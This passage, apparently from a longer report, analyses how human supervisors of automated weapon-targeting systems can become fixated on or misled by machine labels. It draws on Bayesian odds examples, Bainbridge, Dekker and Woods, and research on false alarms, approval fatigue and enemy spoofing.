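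Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 unidentified aircraft approaching a ship are hostile and 800 are civilian, and that the system labels 90% of each kind correctly. It will label 180 hostile aircraft and 80 civilian ones "hostile", so the odds that an aircraft with that label is hostile are 9 to 4, whether the label appears on one screen or three.

Three independent systems, each as accurate as the first, would all call the aircraft "hostile" in about 146 of the 200 hostile cases and in only about one of the 800 civilian cases. The table gives the odds that the aircraft is hostile in this situation and the previous one. The contrary cue in the third row is three times as likely to come from a civilian aircraft as from a hostile one.

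| Evidence | Three independent systems | Three screens showing one track |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 4 (20%) | 1 to 4 (20%) |
| Three "hostile" labels | 729 to 4 (99.5%) | 9 to 4 (69%) |
| Three "hostile" labels, then one contrary cue | 243 to 4 (98.4%) | 3 to 4 (43%) |
| Three "civilian" labels | 1 to 2,916 (0.03%) | 1 to 36 (2.7%) |

When all the screens draw on one track, a single contrary cue makes the aircraft more likely civilian than hostile. A supervisor who mistakes the screens for independent systems would need five. This supervisor would look fixated to an observer after dismissing four warnings in a row, but their reasoning would be sound except that they counted one source as several. Telling them where each screen gets its data would help more than urging them to keep an open mind.

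The mistake also affects how the supervisor reads reassuring labels. If all three screens show "civilian", the supervisor may think there is almost no chance of an attack when the chance is about 1 in 37.

A fused track may well be more reliable than any one of its sensors. If it combines three good sensors, their agreement has already made the label more accurate, and copying the label to more screens adds no evidence. To check the label independently, the supervisor needs a source outside the track, such as a direct view of the aircraft or a reply by radio.

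### Failures that automation hides

Hidden symptoms slowed every crew in the Halden simulator. This condition carries over to targeting, which has close equivalents, such as a faulty receiver that makes friendly aircraft appear not to reply, or a target record that nobody has updated. Automation adds another way for symptoms to be hidden.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure, as when a controller keeps topping up a leaking tank. The trend becomes visible only when the controller can no longer compensate, and by then the operator may not be able to recover.

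A classification program could hide a developing error in a similar way. Suppose it recalculates the probability that an object is a missile every ten seconds, and displays the label "missile" whenever the probability is above 50%. As evidence arrives, the probability drops from 95% to 88%, then 76%, 63%, 52% and finally 41%. The label stays the same for 50 seconds and then disappears. A supervisor who could see the probabilities would have reason to doubt the label after about 20 seconds.

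Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also monitor the variables they control for unusual movement, and that they fail obviously instead of gradually getting worse. For a targeting display, that would mean showing a falling probability before the label changes. It is unclear whether the directive's requirement for feedback on "system status" covers this, since a classifier can be working properly while the probability it assigns to its label falls.

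She also doubted that a person can check a computer's decisions as it makes them. Designers often use a computer because it is faster than a person and can take more into account, so the person can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. If operators need to follow the details, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. Her paper is an argument about industrial plants and reports no experiment on weapons, but the same difficulty arises wherever the machine is faster than its supervisor.

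### Testing the label before the shot

The fastest Halden crew shut off the feedwater and watched the level, and the anesthesia residents who succeeded had carried their treatments far enough to rule out some diagnoses. Both groups could act, see the result and change their minds. But an attack is a poor test of an identification because it destroys most of the evidence the supervisor could have learned from. The target disappears from the screen whether it was a missile or a friendly jet, so a mistaken attack looks like a success at first.

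The tests therefore have to come before the attack, which changes the form of this condition. A supervisor can challenge an aircraft by radio, ask another unit to look, or send a drone to take new pictures of a building. The results may be hard to interpret. The crew of the Vincennes counted the airliner's silence against it, although its pilots may not have known the warnings were for them. A challenge is useful only if an innocent aircraft would probably receive it, understand it and respond in time.

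Time also limits which tests are possible. Halden crews had 20 minutes or more to find the ruptured tube. People planning an attack on a building may have days, which is enough time to revise a diagnosis or to fixate on one, so the fault-management evidence applies fairly directly to them. A crew defending a ship may have a minute or two, and some missile defense crews have only seconds. When they have only seconds, as with Patriot, the danger is that they accept a label without checking it, rather than that they fixate on it.

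Bainbridge argued that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For a weapon, this would mean judging the fastest modes by how accurately the machine classifies targets, without counting the human veto as a safeguard.

People managing a fault can often gain time by stabilizing the system first, as the heart-surgery team did when its patient's blood pressure collapsed. For a planned attack, the equivalent is to wait, which usually has little downside. But holding fire could be fatal for a ship with a possible missile approaching. The advice to stabilize first therefore carries over to planned attacks but often fails in self-defense.

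### Too early to justify, too late to help

Even a supervisor with several minutes may find no good moment to step in. Dekker and Woods studied this problem in a proposed air traffic control system in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999). Pilots would choose their own routes, and controllers would act only when something went wrong, an arrangement called management by exception. A supervisor with a veto has a similar job.

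Four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher worked through an imagined incident. An aircraft reported starting to climb, then lost its radio and stopped transmitting its altitude near two crossing streams of traffic. The group could not establish how high it was, or agree whether it would head for its home base or the nearest suitable airport.

One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft immediately. The others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might space the aircraft farther apart than necessary. Having every pilot announce each maneuver would flood the controllers with messages. Controlling only the leading aircraft could make matters worse, because nobody would know what the ones behind would do. A general warning would contain little useful information while the controllers didn't know the pilots' intentions. The group ended up with an option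 that left the controllers with no control over the situation.

Dekker and Woods concluded that the controllers were in a double bind, because they had little evidence to justify the disruption of stepping in early, but waiting for more used up the time they needed to act on it. An automatic alarm does not solve this, because someone still has to set its threshold, and it typically sounds too early or too late. Dekker and Woods recommended a machine that continuously shows the supervisor how much difficulty it is having, and why.

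A weapon supervisor with a veto could face the same dilemma. An early veto based on one odd reading may stop the defense against what is probably a real missile, but by the time the evidence is convincing, the weapon may have fired. If the weapon has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, the supervisor might instead require approval for one doubtful track and leave the rest under automatic control.

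Supervisors may not learn from experience when to step in. Dekker and Woods suggest that a close call after a late intervention makes controllers act earlier next time. But an early intervention removes the evidence of whether it was needed, so controllers may gradually go back to waiting. A weapon supervisor may learn little from the attacks they allow, but they learn more from a veto, because an aircraft that then flies past harmlessly was probably no threat.

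The study was small and exploratory. Participants discussed still pictures of a radar screen with no time limit, and their decisions had no consequences. The study shows that experienced people could not agree on when or how to intervene in a difficult case, but it did not measure how late they would intervene in a real one. Dekker and Woods also claim that training cannot remove the dilemma, which is plausible, but the study did not test it.

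### Many tracks and many alarms

People in the laboratory tended to finish with one fault before turning to the next, and a supervisor facing an attack by many drones and missiles must also choose whether to finish with one object before turning to another. In an invented example, an object 20 nautical miles from a ship and closing at 480 knots arrives in two and a half minutes. If the ship has to fire at least 45 seconds before the object arrives, the supervisor has 105 seconds to check what it is. With four such objects at once, the supervisor has about 26 seconds for each, less the time lost in switching between them.

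Cognitive lock-up therefore carries over, and the danger it creates depends on the kind of supervision. If the supervisor has to approve each attack, a real missile may get through while they study another track. If they can only veto attacks, the weapon may attack a friendly aircraft that they never looked at.

False alarms also occurred in the fault-management experiments, where they changed how often maritime students checked their systems and slowed their work. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe how false alarms could affect a technician who watches for cyberattacks on a submarine. Many alerts come from software settings that the crew can't correct at sea, so the technician learns to ignore whole categories and eventually stops believing the display. Conklin et al. point out that this is a rational response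 to many false alarms, but disastrous when an alert is real.

Conklin and colleagues cite figures that suggest how common false alarms are in other fields. In a survey by the company Vectra AI, computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and said 83% were false. In hospitals, between 85% and 99.4% of alarms were invalid. Neither figure measures how often a targeting system raises a false alarm. Conklin and colleagues also propose a design but did no experiment.

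The effect of false alarms on fixation would depend on what the alarms were about. If a system often labels harmless aircraft "hostile" and crews find out, they should become quicker to doubt the label, though perhaps too slow to respond to a real attack. If it often warns "possibly civilian" about aircraft that turn out to be hostile, crews will learn to dismiss a warning that ought to change their minds. So this condition carries over in a changed form, and its strength is unknown.

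Requests for approval can wear people down even when most are correct. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on a user's behalf. After many prompts, users stop paying close attention to what they approve. A weapon operator has a stronger reason to stay alert than someone approving code changes, but Bainbridge, drawing on vigilance studies, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

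### A second person with the same picture

In Woods's simulated nuclear emergencies, only outsiders noticed the wrong diagnoses, although a newcomer at Three Mile Island was puzzled by the readings and still did not find the leak. In targeting, a fresh observer might be a second operator, another ship or a distant headquarters. But if the fused track is wrong, anyone who sees it may reach the same wrong diagnosis, even with no prior commitment to it.

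The fresh observer therefore also needs separate evidence, which may exist but be hard to gather in time. In the air traffic study, one controller suggested asking the airline whether the silent aircraft was climbing, and a colleague complained about how much coordination this would take. Dekker and Woods warned that all the knowledge needed to resolve an incident could be somewhere in a system without anyone managing to put it together.

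Military units may also lose contact with outside help when they need it. Conklin and colleagues note that a deep submarine limiting its transmissions cannot consult cyber experts ashore. A ship under attack may have working radios but no time to consult anyone. For a planned attack, an analyst who has not seen the first assessment could examine new images before anyone tells them what the building is supposed to be.

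### An enemy who supplies the evidence

An enemy can find out which cues a system relies on and imitate them. Equipment faults don't adapt in this way. The lamp at Three Mile Island misled the crew into thinking a leaking valve was closed, but it would have worked the same way if they had learned to distrust it. The directive's definition of "failure" therefore includes spoofing and decoys, along with software errors and human mistakes, and weapons must pass tests against opponents who adapt.

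Deception changes how much a contrary cue should count. Suppose that 90% of civilian aircraft and 30% of hostile ones send a civilian transponder code. A civilian aircraft is three times as likely as a hostile one to send the code, so receiving it changes the earlier odds of 9 to 4 in favor of "hostile" to 3 to 4. If attackers start sending the code so often that 80% of hostile aircraft do, receiving it lowers the odds only to 2 to 1, and the aircraft is still probably hostile.

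A supervisor who disregards the code in the second case is reasoning well, even if the aircraft proves to be an airliner. Fixation is harder to recognize in war than in a power plant because "it could be a trick" is sometimes the right answer. But the same explanation can be used to dismiss any evidence. One safeguard is to decide in advance which cues an attacker could easily fake. An attacker can transmit a false code with little effort, but following an airline route at a steady climb for several minutes gives the defenders time and may spoil the attack.

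An enemy can also plant the first cue, for example by making a friendly or civilian aircraft look hostile. Fault-management research offers little guidance on this because its false readings came from broken equipment or experimenters, and none of the crews faced an opponent who watched their responses and adapted.

### Whether automation removes fixation or moves it

Some of the causes of human fixation need not apply to a machine. A program can keep a probability for each possible identification and update all of them with each new measurement. It does not get tired or face social pressure to defend an earlier judgment. Bainbridge accepted that a computer can make fully specified decisions faster than a person, using more factors and more precise criteria. In the Vincennes incident, the ship's system had the airliner's altitude right while members of the crew had it wrong.

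The machine, however, may misclassify an object before any person has seen the evidence, and the Patriot attacks show that this can kill. A supervisor who receives only the label has no earlier diagnosis of their own to compare it with, and may have nothing else to check. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that relying on automation erodes the skills people need to oversee it, though much of their evidence comes from office work and programming.

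Designers may also require strong evidence before the software changes a target's label, because a label that changed with every noisy measurement would be useless. This makes the display steadier but prolongs the software's mistakes. The simulated doctor in the anesthesia model faced the same trade-off between abandoning a diagnosis too soon and keeping it too long. With a weapon, engineers make this choice months or years before the weapon is used, and the supervisor may not know what they chose.

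Automation could both reduce fixation and entrench errors in the same weapon. If the program tracks several possible identifications but the screen shows only the leading one, the supervisor gets no benefit from the others. Showing them all might not be enough, though, since physicians who saw an AI's list of possible diagnoses were hardly more accurate than those who had no advice. Fatal incidents support the claim that automation can entrench an error, but no trial has yet tested whether it frees people from fixation. A fair trial would give two groups of operators the same track and vary only whether the second most likely identification and the evidence for it stayed on the screen.
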